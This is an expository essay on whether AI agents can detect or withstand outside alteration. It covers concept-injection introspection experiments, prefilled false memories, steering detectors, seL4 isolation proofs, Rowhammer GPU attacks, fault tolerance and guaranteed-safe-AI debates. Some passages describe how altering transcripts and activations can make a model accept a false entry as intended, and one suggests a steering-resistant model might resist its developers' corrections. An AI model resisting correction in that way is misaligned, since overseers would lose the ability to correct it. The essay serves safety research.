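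With no further information, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The model could also pick several of the nine concepts from a list. In the best setting, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

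It is less clear that the model understood the question. Injection barely affected answers to plain factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In some settings this increase was larger than the one for the question about injection. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when meaningless filler text replaced the document and the question was a vague one about whether some concept seemed especially prominent. The document lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The Qwen model did about as well when the prompt wrongly stated that researchers had changed its weights, so it probably couldn't identify the kind of alteration.

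Lederman and Mahowald also found evidence that detection comes before any odd output. In many trials, Qwen's first word already showed whether it would report an injection. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer hardly changed detection, but when the injection was in the middle or later layers, stopping it made the model much less likely to mention the right concept.

Naming the concept therefore seems to be a separate process from detecting the change. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The model probably detects that something is unusual and guesses what it is, and the continuing injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word. An engineer could take such a report as weak evidence of a change, but should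 put little trust in the model's account of what changed.

### Words the model didn't write

Many interfaces let a user write the beginning of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. If the transcript counts as the agent's memory, prefilling inserts a false memory of having written that text.

Lindsey prefilled an answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. Normally it replied that the word was an accident. When he injected the activations for "bread" into the conversation before the prefilled word, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the prefilled word.

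The text was the same each time, so the model must have relied partly on its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. This differs from Orseau and Ring's policy check, in which the agent recalculates what it would have done. This reliance also means that someone who can change both the transcript and the stored activations can make a false entry look intended.

Other tests make it harder to tell where a correct answer comes from. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. The prompt also asked it to look for abrupt changes of style and phrases it wouldn't naturally use. A model could do this just by reading the text. One prompt in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* allowed only "me" or "not me" as an answer, with no reasoning.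 The model couldn't analyse the text in writing, but it could still respond to an odd style.

### Training a model to detect changes

Developers can train models to detect injections far more reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on examples with and without injected concepts, then tested them on 121 new concepts. After training, the best model, another Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven gave false alarms in the main test without injections.

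The detectors work only for changes that resemble those in training. Rivera and Africa calculated concept activations by ten other methods. Gemma 2 9B detected at least 64% of the injections whose direction was close to the training examples, but at most 9% of the others. It also ignored random noise 94% of the time. The researchers counted this as correct because they wanted the model to respond to meaningful concepts, but it would be a failure in an agent exposed to radiation.

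Training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the learned changes at 90% strength kept detection at 100% in one test, but the mathematics score recovered only to 33.2%.

Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered models towards a wrong answer to a factual question, the trained Gemma gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the original. The other four models they tested also became easier to steer. This is partly because strong steering made the original models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened safety behaviour. Even without steering, the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training.

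### Recovering partway through an answer

Some models occasionally recover from steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began an explanation of probability by discussing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second still contained a stray reference to the physics of light because the steering continued throughout.

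Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers from this model, and in less than 1% of answers from four smaller models. The models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. So steering caused the restarts, but the model could still have been reacting to its own off-topic text.

McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model in the same test corrected itself 2–3% of the time, and about half of its corrections succeeded. So off-topic text alone can trigger a correction, and steering seems to make correction harder.

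The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain this way. Its latest sentences are on topic, which may help keep it on topic, but the researchers estimate that this recent text explains about half of the quality of the recovered answer. The cause of the rest is unknown. When they gave a steered model an on-topic passage of the same length to continue, it improved less than half as much as it did after correcting itself.

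A simple instruction to return to the topic after straying from it raised the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful.

Developers also use steering to make models safer, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model cannot distinguish this from an attack. A model that resists steering well might also resist its developers' corrections, much as the agents that learned to avoid the whisky also disabled the off switch.

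## What have proofs of isolation and fault tolerance established?

Trained models fail to detect many of the changes that researchers make inside them, so engineers try to prevent such changes or make them harmless. Proofs show that some of these protections work, either against interference from other programs on the same computer or against hardware faults. All of the proofs rest on assumptions, and some of the attacks described earlier succeed by violating those assumptions.

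### Noninterference

The standard definition of isolation comes from *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982), which models a computer as a machine whose users (people or programs) change its state by giving commands. The model also specifies what each user sees in each state, such as the contents of a file.

Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Let w∖G be the same sequence with every command from a group of users G deleted, and let view(u, w) be what user u sees after w. Then G does not interfere with u if

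view(u, w) = view(u, w∖G) for every sequence w.

In other words, u always sees what it would have seen if G had done nothing.

Suppose an agent saves the number 5 in its notes and another program overwrites it with 9. When the agent reads its notes, it sees 9. It would have seen 5 without the other program's command, so that program interferes with the agent. If the computer blocks the write, the agent sees 5 whether or not the other program attempts it. A proof of isolation has to cover every possible sequence of commands, whereas a test can only try some of them.

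The same definition can express secrecy or protection against alteration, which security researchers call integrity. For secrecy, G is the group of users who know the secret and u is someone who shouldn't learn it, while for an agent's integrity, G is everyone who shouldn't be able to change the agent and u is the agent itself. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete the file don't interfere with u, none of them can change what u reads from it.

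Noninterference also rules out influences that never vary, which Critch's infiltration measure does not detect. If another program overwrote the agent's notes with the same text at every step, infiltration would be zero, but noninterference would fail because deleting the program's commands would change what the agent reads.

But a cosmic ray isn't a command, so the definition doesn't cover it. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave out fault tolerance. They also divide the work on a secure system into four steps, of which only the last is purely mathematical: find out what its users need, write this down as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement.

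### The integrity theorem for seL4

One of the strongest integrity proofs for working software covers seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that fully controls the hardware, so a bug in it can expose every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 because it leaves file systems, network software and device drivers to ordinary programs (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

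A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a region of memory, only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a token that identifies the object and specifies what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores these tokens itself, so programs can't forge them. RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) reports a proof that a program can't write to memory without a write capability, and that the kernel won't do so on its behalf.

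Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, give the full theorem. It starts with a policy P, written by the system's designer, which groups everything on the computer into components and lists what each may do to the others. Let s be the state of the computer when component a calls the kernel, and s′ the state when the kernel has finished. Then

if rights(s) ⊆ P, then change(s, s′) is allowed for a, and rights(s′) ⊆ P.

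Here rights(s) means all the rights that components have in state s, and ⊆ means that P includes all of them. An allowed change can alter a's own memory and objects in any way. It can alter anything else only where P permits it, such as by delivering a message to a component that is waiting for one.

The theorem has to cover rights as well as changes. Otherwise, a component could gain a new right in one call and use it in the next. Because the rights stay within P, the theorem also applies to every later call. P also has to meet certain conditions. For example, it can't give one component complete control over another, and if one component can pass capabilities to another, the two must count as one.

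If an agent's log is in one component and a web browser is in another that may only send messages to the agent, the browser can't edit the log, however many bugs it has. It can still pass on a prompt injection, because P permits messages. The theorem also doesn't protect a component from code running inside it, so if the agent runs downloaded code in the same component as its log, that code can rewrite the log.

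Sewell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. The device's router is a copy of Linux, which has too much code to verify, but the theorem limits what it can change. When the user switches networks, a small manager program deletes the router and starts a new one. The manager has too much power for the theorem to limit it, so engineers have to verify its code. They would also have to verify the code of a program that restarts or updates an AI agent.

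The theorem concerns a mathematical description of the kernel. A separate proof connects this description to the kernel's C code, and on some processors another proof connects the C code to the binary code that the machine runs. On those processors, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Chlipala explains in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* why extending a proof shrinks the trusted base. If a proof covers the components on both sides of an interface, nobody has to trust the description of the interface, because any serious mistake in it would make the proof fail.

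These proofs apply only to particular versions of seL4. For the 64-bit x86 processors common in servers, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof that the kernel meets its specification, but no integrity proof. On 64-bit Arm processors, the proofs now cover integrity and secrecy, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Barry (2026) explains that this work had to deal with floating-point registers, whose contents can remain when the processor switches between programs. The proofs also cover only one processor core at a time, although Heiser reports that work on a version for several cores is under way.

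### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions. These are the main ones that matter for integrity:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | A particle or a Rowhammer attack flips a bit |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into a correct initial state | A bug gives a program rights that the policy forbids |
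| The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct | A bug corrupts data as the processor enters or leaves the kernel |
| The kernel manages the memory caches correctly | The kernel reads an out-of-date value |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | A faulty driver makes a network card overwrite the kernel |

The assumption about devices matters for AI because most large models run on GPUs, which can usually read and write main memory directly. Computers often have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the proof doesn't cover that unit in any verified version of seL4. The proof also doesn't cover the GPU's own memory, so it wouldn't have ruled out the GPUBreach attack, in which one program used Rowhammer to change another program's data there.

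The consequences of a bit flip depend on where it happens. A flip in the agent's own memory changes the agent, but the kernel still protects the other components from it, because the flip does nothing that the agent's own program couldn't have done. A flip in the kernel's record of capabilities could give the browser permission to write to the agent's log. The rights would then no longer be within P, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about later calls. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if radiation, overclocking or Rowhammer makes the hardware misbehave.

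Wrong assumptions about hardware have undermined a proof before. Researchers proved that a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, kept them isolated, but their model of the hardware had no caches. The same researchers showed that the result fails on machines where a program can reach the same memory both through the cache and around it. Chlipala gives the better-known example of Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use timing to extract secrets and that exploited processor behaviour formal descriptions had left out. These attacks leak information but don't alter it, and seL4's integrity proof doesn't assume that such leaks are impossible.

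There is also some practical evidence that seL4's software isolation works. At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers to take over a drone that used seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. This probably isn't much evidence of resistance to radiation or voltage attacks.

### Proofs against up to k faults

Proofs about hardware faults compare the same two cases as noninterference, one with the disturbance and one without. Let F be a set of faults, |F| the number of faults in it, and out(x, F) the circuit's output for input x when those faults occur. The circuit corrects up to k faults if

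out(x, F) = out(x, ∅) for every input x and every F with |F| ≤ k,

where ∅ means no faults. It detects up to k faults if it raises an alarm whenever the two outputs differ. The fault model determines what F can contain, such as a flip in any stored bit.

Error-correcting memory provides a simple example. Suppose a memory stores every bit four times, so the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. If the original was 0000, flips have these effects:

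| Flips | Example | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Corrects it to 0000 |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid patterns are equally close |
| 3 | 0111 | "Corrects" it to 1111 and reports nothing |

This memory corrects one fault and detects two because its valid patterns differ in four places. After one flip, the memory is one flip away from the right pattern and three from the wrong one, so the fault can be corrected. After two, it is equally far from both, so the faults can be detected but not corrected. Server memory typically gives the same guarantee for a whole block of data, using far fewer extra bits per bit of data.

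The GPUThor attack got past error correction by causing three bit flips in one block. The mathematics behind the guarantee was right, but its fault model didn't allow for that many flips.

Circuits that calculate are harder to check than memory, because a fault can spread through many later steps and can also hit the part of the circuit that looks for faults. A circuit with 10,000 wires has 10,000 possible single faults, about 50 million pairs and about 170 billion triples, and each can occur with different inputs and at different times. Engineers therefore express the question as a logic problem and use a program called a solver to search for faults that cause a wrong output without an alarm. If the solver shows that there are none, every fault covered by the search either leaves the output correct or raises an alarm.

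Here, k is the number of faults in the model, which may differ from the number of physical events. One particle can flip several neighbouring bits, so a circuit that tolerates any single flip might still fail when one particle strikes it.

### Voting among three copies

Engineers often tolerate faults by running three copies of a calculation and taking the majority answer. This corrects any fault that affects only one copy. If several copies can fail at once, engineers also need to know how likely that is.

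Suppose each copy gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others, and the voter always works. In the worst case, wrong copies agree with each other, so the vote fails whenever at least two copies are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the one that is right. All three are wrong with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

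3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.001, the vote fails about 3 times in a million, less than 1/300 as often as a single copy. Voting helps only if p is below one half. If p were 0.6, the vote would fail about 65% of the time.

Now suppose that some common cause, such as a surge in the power supply, makes all the copies wrong with probability 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times rarer than a fault in one copy, yet it causes most of the failures:

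| Copies | Failures per million, independent faults only | Failures per million, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| 3 | about 3 | about 13 |
| 5 | about 0.01 | about 10 |

With three copies, the common cause accounts for about 77% of failures. Using five copies almost eliminates the other failures but doesn't reduce those from the common cause, so separating the power supplies would help more.

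About half of the faulty processors at Alibaba had faults on every core, so running the three copies on separate cores of one chip wouldn't make their failures independent. Loading three copies of a model from the same altered file would be even worse, because all three would probably vote for the same wrong answer.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

The voter can fail too. Suppose it reverses the correct result of the vote with probability ε, and each copy is wrong with probability η. The output is then wrong with probability

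η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε and η are both 0.001, the probability of error is about 0.001003, slightly worse than using one copy without a voter. Adding more gates can't bring the error below ε, because the last gate can always fail. But voting can stop errors from building up over a long calculation.

Take a calculation with 1,000 steps in which each step reverses the answer with probability 0.001. Without any voting, the final answer is wrong about 43% of the time. Now run three copies, with three separate voters after each step, each feeding one copy. Both the step and the voter can fail, so a copy goes wrong with probability of about 0.002 per step. Two go wrong together with probability of about

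3 × 0.002² = 0.000012.

When three copies of a calculation are checked by three voters, every voter reads the same three answers, so once two are wrong, the voters usually pass the error on to every copy. The chance of two answers being wrong at the same step adds up to about 1.2% over 1,000 steps, and over 100,000 steps it will probably happen at least once. Longer calculations therefore need more copies.

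In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable circuits from unreliable gates. If gates fail independently, each with a small enough fixed probability, they can form a circuit that performs any calculation with only a small probability of a wrong final answer. Longer calculations don't require more reliable gates. His design carries each signal on a bundle of wires, takes votes among them, and mixes the wires between votes to keep errors from clustering. The chance that most of a bundle is wrong falls exponentially with the number of wires, so a much longer calculation needs only slightly more wires per bundle.

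The formula for η′ shows that when the vote is repeated with independent inputs each time, the error can settle at a low level only if the gates' failure probability ε is below 1/6. Otherwise the error drifts towards one half, where the output is no better than a coin toss.

Gács stresses in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that results of this kind require faults to be transient, meaning that a fault can change the value a part holds but not the rule by which the part works. Some real faults aren't transient. The worst of ByteDance's defective GPUs repeated their errors every time, and von Neumann's guarantee doesn't cover a gate that always fails. The circuit might still work with only a few such gates, but that would need a separate proof.

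### A computation wholly inside a noisy world

An engineer designs the layout of von Neumann's circuits for each calculation, with many connections between parts. Gács studied a simpler system, the cellular automaton, which is a line or grid of identical cells. At each step, every cell updates its state by the same rule, using only its own state and those of its neighbours. Any cell can fail at any time, including those that carry out repairs, so no cell is a safe place for a backup or a voter.

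Each part of such a computer has to correct errors continuously. If two large enough copies were compared only now and then, both would probably have gone wrong between comparisons. When the cells are arranged in a line, a simple vote among neighbours isn't enough to correct errors. If a long row of cells has wrongly changed from 0 to 1, a cell at the edge of that row has zeros on one side and ones on the other, and a vote can't determine which are wrong.

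The mathematician Andrei Toom found a rule that works in two dimensions. Each cell adopts the majority state among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. A patch of wrong cells then shrinks from its north-eastern corner, where both neighbours are still right. Gács and others used this rule to design a three-dimensional computer. It repeats each cell of a one-dimensional calculation across a plane, and Toom's rule corrects errors within each plane. Each plane's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the calculation's size. Gács says that nobody could build this computer to an arbitrary size, because correcting errors produces heat and every cell would need its own route for the heat to escape.

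On a line, he groups the cells into blocks called colonies. Each colony acts as one cell of a second automaton, colonies of those cells act as cells of a third, and so on. Damaging a cell at one level takes at least two faults close together at the level below, so an error rate of ε becomes roughly ε² at the next level. If one ignores the constants, a rate of one in a million becomes one in 10¹², then one in 10²⁴.

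The colonies exist only as data in the cells, so noise can damage them too. A colony uses spare copies to correct damage to the information it stores. Cells that don't fit their neighbours' structure erase themselves, and the neighbours rebuild them. Noise could also change the program that a colony follows, so Gács builds the program into the rule that every cell obeys. This works because he assumes that noise can't change the rule.

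Gács proved that, for some noise level above zero, an infinite line of cells can store information forever, with each cell having the right value with a probability of more than 2/3 at every moment. The same construction can carry out any computation. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024) describes the automaton as stable against any amount of noise, but the theorem holds only if the noise is weak enough. The paper also reports that very few people have simulated the automaton, because it is so large and complicated. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle more than how to build a machine.

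A real machine has a finite number of cells, and any finite noisy automaton eventually forgets everything. It can still last a long time. For N cells, Gács showed that the probability of a wrong value at time t is at most

d₁ε + t × ε^h(N), where h(N) = N^(c₂ / log log N)

and d₁ and c₂ are constants. The first term is always there, because any cell can have just failed. The second grows with time, but adding cells makes it shrink very quickly.

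Under the theorem, an adversary can choose what state a failed cell takes, and faults in different cells can be related. But for any k cells at one moment, the probability that they all fail must be at most εᵏ, whatever happened before. This rules out most shared causes of failure. If a power surge hits a particular set of 1,000 cells at once with probability 1 in 100,000, then ε has to be at least the thousandth root of 0.00001, or about 0.99, and the theorem is useless at that noise level.

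The computation also depends on the rule that tells each cell how to update, and it can't repair that rule. In a physical machine, the circuits inside each cell determine the rule, and wear can change how they work.

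## Can any proof about an embedded agent exclude outside alteration?

Gács's proof that his cells can store information forever depends on the assumption that noise never changes the rule they follow. The seL4 theorem depends on a similar assumption about the processor. No proof can rule out outside alteration of an agent that is entirely part of its environment without some assumption of this kind.

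### An agent on the environment's tape

Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment of their fully embedded agent as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. One tape holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other working memory, and no separate computer runs the agent.

The agent begins as a string of bits, π₁, which its programmers choose. The environment then writes the next contents of the tape, π₂, followed by π₃, and so on. The programmers decide how long π₁ can be, but after that the environment determines even the agent's length.

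Let ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) be the probability that the environment writes πₜ after the earlier contents. Let u be a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ the weight of step t. The value of a history is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = the sum over all πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [ γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ].

The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value. The formula has no separate term for actions because the environment computes them too. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the writer of the initial program makes a genuine choice.

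They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are either live or dead. The agent is a patch of cells containing a "heart", a pattern that gives a utility of 1 as long as it survives. Small travelling patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best agent is the one whose heart is expected to last longest.

### Every guarantee leaves out some worlds

Suppose the programmers want to prove that the heart will survive the first step in any environment. Let G be the set of tape contents that count as intact. They need a π₁ for which

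π₂ is in G, for every computable environment.

If some string s is not in G, the program "write s on the agent's tape" is a computable environment. In that environment π₂ is s whatever π₁ was, so the claim is false for every possible agent. The programmers could avoid this only by letting G contain every string, and then the guarantee would rule nothing out.

Orseau and Ring don't state this argument, but it follows from their model. They point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives it zero reward and gives all other agents a reward of 1. That environment has to recognise the agent's code, whereas the environment that writes s doesn't read it.

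A high-probability guarantee has a similar limit. If each environment has a weight that halves with every extra bit of its program, as in AIXI's sum, a 20-bit program that overwrites the agent at the first step has a weight of about one in a million. No choice of π₁ can lower that. Surviving the first step rules this program out, but another program might overwrite the agent at step 1,000,000 instead. Specifying that number takes roughly 20 more bits, so this program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight, but no record of survival before that step can refute it.

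The overwriting argument supports Wyeth and Hutter's doubt that a model with so few assumptions is useful. A model that allows every environment implies nothing about whether the agent survives. Orseau and Ring say that we know too little about ρ for our own universe. They add that it evidently lets intelligent agents last for some time, partly because their skulls protect them.

With a few assumptions about physics, a proof can exclude outside alteration for a limited time. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so no influence can travel faster than one cell per step. Suppose the heart is a square of four live cells, which stays the same if nothing disturbs it, and every other cell within a distance of 100 is dead. Nothing farther away can then affect the heart for 100 steps, however those distant cells are arranged. This guarantee depends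 on both the rule and the empty surroundings. In the physical world, influences can't travel faster than light, so knowing everything within 100 metres of a chip would let us rule out unforeseen influences on it for about a third of a microsecond.

### Does the machine match the model?

When a guarantee covers only some worlds, someone has to find out whether the real world is one of them. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that this is an empirical question, which a proof about a program can't settle. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that proofs themselves can be wrong. In 2007, for example, researchers published a four-page security proof for a new kind of digital signature. The proof contained an error, and two years later others showed that the scheme was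 easy to break.

Andrew Dickson gives a practical example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had no bugs that would make it fail. Their proof didn't cover a short circuit or a defective transistor. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

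Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a machine matches the one a proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a customer who uses a model over the internet can't inspect the machine. He concludes that such guarantees would require intensive, continuous inspection, which would create its own security risks. For catching alterations, it matters most that the inspection is continuous, because a chip that matched the proof's description last month may since have worn out.

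Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the best-developed reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose pairing an AI system with a world model, which describes how its outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. They argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

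The guarantee can also include doubts about the model. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps if the model is right, and that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of going wrong, given that it has been right so far. The system is then safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a million, this gives 99.9% for 1,000 steps, about 37% for a million steps and less than 0.01% for ten million. The same proof can therefore be very reassuring about a short task but nearly useless for an agent that runs all year. An attacker makes matters worse because ε is no longer a fixed property of the hardware. The rate at which memory fails in ordinary use is a poor guide to how it behaves when someone is trying to flip its bits.

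*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the real world. That is true, but the new problem may be easier. The seL4 proofs, for example, replaced a question about every possible sequence of commands with a fairly short list of assumptions, mostly about hardware, which engineers can investigate one at a time.

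Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This reply seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a guarantee has to cover every method. For example, the researchers who attacked GPUs with Rowhammer could find vulnerable memory cells by testing the card, without a complete model of its electronics.

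### Routes that nobody listed

A fault model can also fail because its designer overlooked something. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. MIRI recounts that the cryptographer Ron Rivest soon found that an attacker could break the system by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's formal requirements hadn't covered this attack. The hypervisor proof that left out memory caches had a similar gap.

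One response is to start from physics instead of a list of known attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, and Level 4 models have been proved to be "sound abstractions" of physical laws. Roughly, a simplified model is sound if it allows for everything that could happen under the detailed physics.

For example, a simple model of memory might include the rule that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. To prove this model sound, someone would have to show that the equations for electric charge in the chip allow no other change. The proof would fail for a chip that is vulnerable to Rowhammer, even if nobody had thought of Rowhammer in advance. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on provably safe AI, suggests a related defence, which is to build a formal electrical model of Rowhammer and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never access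 memory in a harmful pattern.

This answer is strong in principle, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect immense computational difficulty in practice, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". The known laws might also be incomplete. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro replies that known physics covers everything in ordinary life, up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves fewer than ten electronvolts.

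Not knowing the state of the surroundings is probably a bigger problem than unknown physics. Physicists understand how a neutron flips a bit, but the laws alone don't determine whether a neutron is heading for a particular chip. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that even perfect physical laws can't settle safety questions without facts about the starting conditions. A proof from physics could show that a chip will work correctly if no more than a certain number of particles hit it each hour. That limit is again a fault model, though a better one than a list of attacks someone thought of.

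Level 5 on the same scale has no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might want this level of rigour for sensors. But the overwriting argument shows that no claim that a sensor will stay intact can meet it, because the sensor melts in at least one possible world. Level 5 makes more sense for a claim about a program's outputs, such as that they are always in alphabetical order, assuming the program runs as written.

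### The checker is in the same world

An agent might try to protect itself by storing a proof that its code is correct and checking the proof every morning. An attacker would gain little by altering only the proof, because a working checker would reject an invalid one. But the attacker could change the statement to be proved. If the agent needs to know that its code never edits its log, the attacker could replace that statement with "the code has fewer than 5,000 lines", and a valid proof of the new statement would pass.

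The attacker could also alter the checker. Changing one branch might be enough to make it accept everything, and GPUBreach made this kind of change to a mathematical library. Adding a second checker to watch the first doesn't solve the problem, because the environment can change both. In the overwriting argument, G could be the set of tapes on which every checker is intact. The environment can still write a string outside G, including one containing a report that all is well. Extra checkers help against accidents if one accident is unlikely to affect them all.

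Self-checking may also be too slow. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports ongoing work showing that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This difficulty would remain even if nothing could alter the agent.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, accept that security ultimately rests on the hardware that checks the proofs. They propose keeping the checker simple and separate from the AI. The AI can write code and a proof of any complexity, but it may not write the checker. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python. This greatly reduces what must be trusted, but those 300 lines still depend on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor, which must be trusted too.

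The proof itself can be as long as necessary. In a 2005 message that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, provided that the axioms are consistent, because the extra steps add "no independent sources of failure". By contrast, if each step of an informal argument has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, all the steps are right about 99% of the time in a ten-step argument, but less than 0.01% of the time in one of ten thousand steps.

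This is a good reason to prefer a machine-checked proof to a long informal argument. It doesn't apply to assumptions about the physical world, each of which can fail separately. If a proof depends on 20 independent assumptions that are each 99% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is about 82%, even if the proof is sound. A longer proof also takes longer to check, so a processor error during the check is more likely, but people can repeat the check on different machines.

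### Checking the output instead

Tegmark and Omohundro also propose a way to avoid proving that the agent stays unaltered. They would put secure chips in devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers, and each chip would check that a request meets a formal rule before the device acts. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly allow a guarantee to apply to an AI's output even if nobody understands how the AI works.

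For the clean-up robot, such a chip could require a proof that each planned route avoids people. If radiation changed the robot's map and its new plan led through an occupied room, the chip would reject the plan without needing to detect the change to the map. But it would accept a safe route to the wrong place, and it couldn't prevent a crossed wire between the chip and the wheels from changing the command afterwards.

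The chip now needs protection too. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If the sensors detect tampering, the chip erases its secret keys (zeroisation) and can no longer authorise anything. The designers accept that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any hardware, so they now have to prove only that the chip is either intact or without its keys. The drawback is that someone could disable the device on purpose, perhaps just by heating it.

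The guarantee would still fail if something altered the chip's logic and left the keys in place. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but list it as a challenge for future research. They mention Intel's SGX as an existing secure computing facility, though the Plundervolt attack had already bypassed its protection. Sensors may also miss natural faults, since a single neutron can flip a bit without noticeably warming the chip.

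### Does a missing proof mean there is an attack?

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every possible world that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A statement with no proof is therefore false in at least one such world.

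But that world might not be the real one. Suppose the axioms describe the robot's processor and leave open whether a neutron will ever hit it. The statement "the processor never makes an error" then has no proof, yet in the real world every neutron may happen to miss. Their argument does work for a finite machine if the axioms describe all its inputs and everything it can do, because a search through all its states would then find either a proof or a failure. But we don't know an embedded agent's surroundings in that much detail.

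They also argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. This is true within the system the proof describes. In chess, even a superintelligent player can't legally move a bishop from a white square to a black one, but a player can still pick up the bishop and put it there.

### Dickson and Omohundro

Omohundro's reply to Dickson narrowed their disagreement. He said that engineers can't generally prevent physical failures but can limit how likely failures are, how much damage they do and how easily an attacker can cause them. He compared this to building bridges, where engineers have equations, measurements of materials and rules for safe designs, and collapses are rare. A proof checker could confirm that a design follows the rules, so nobody would have to take the designer's word for it.

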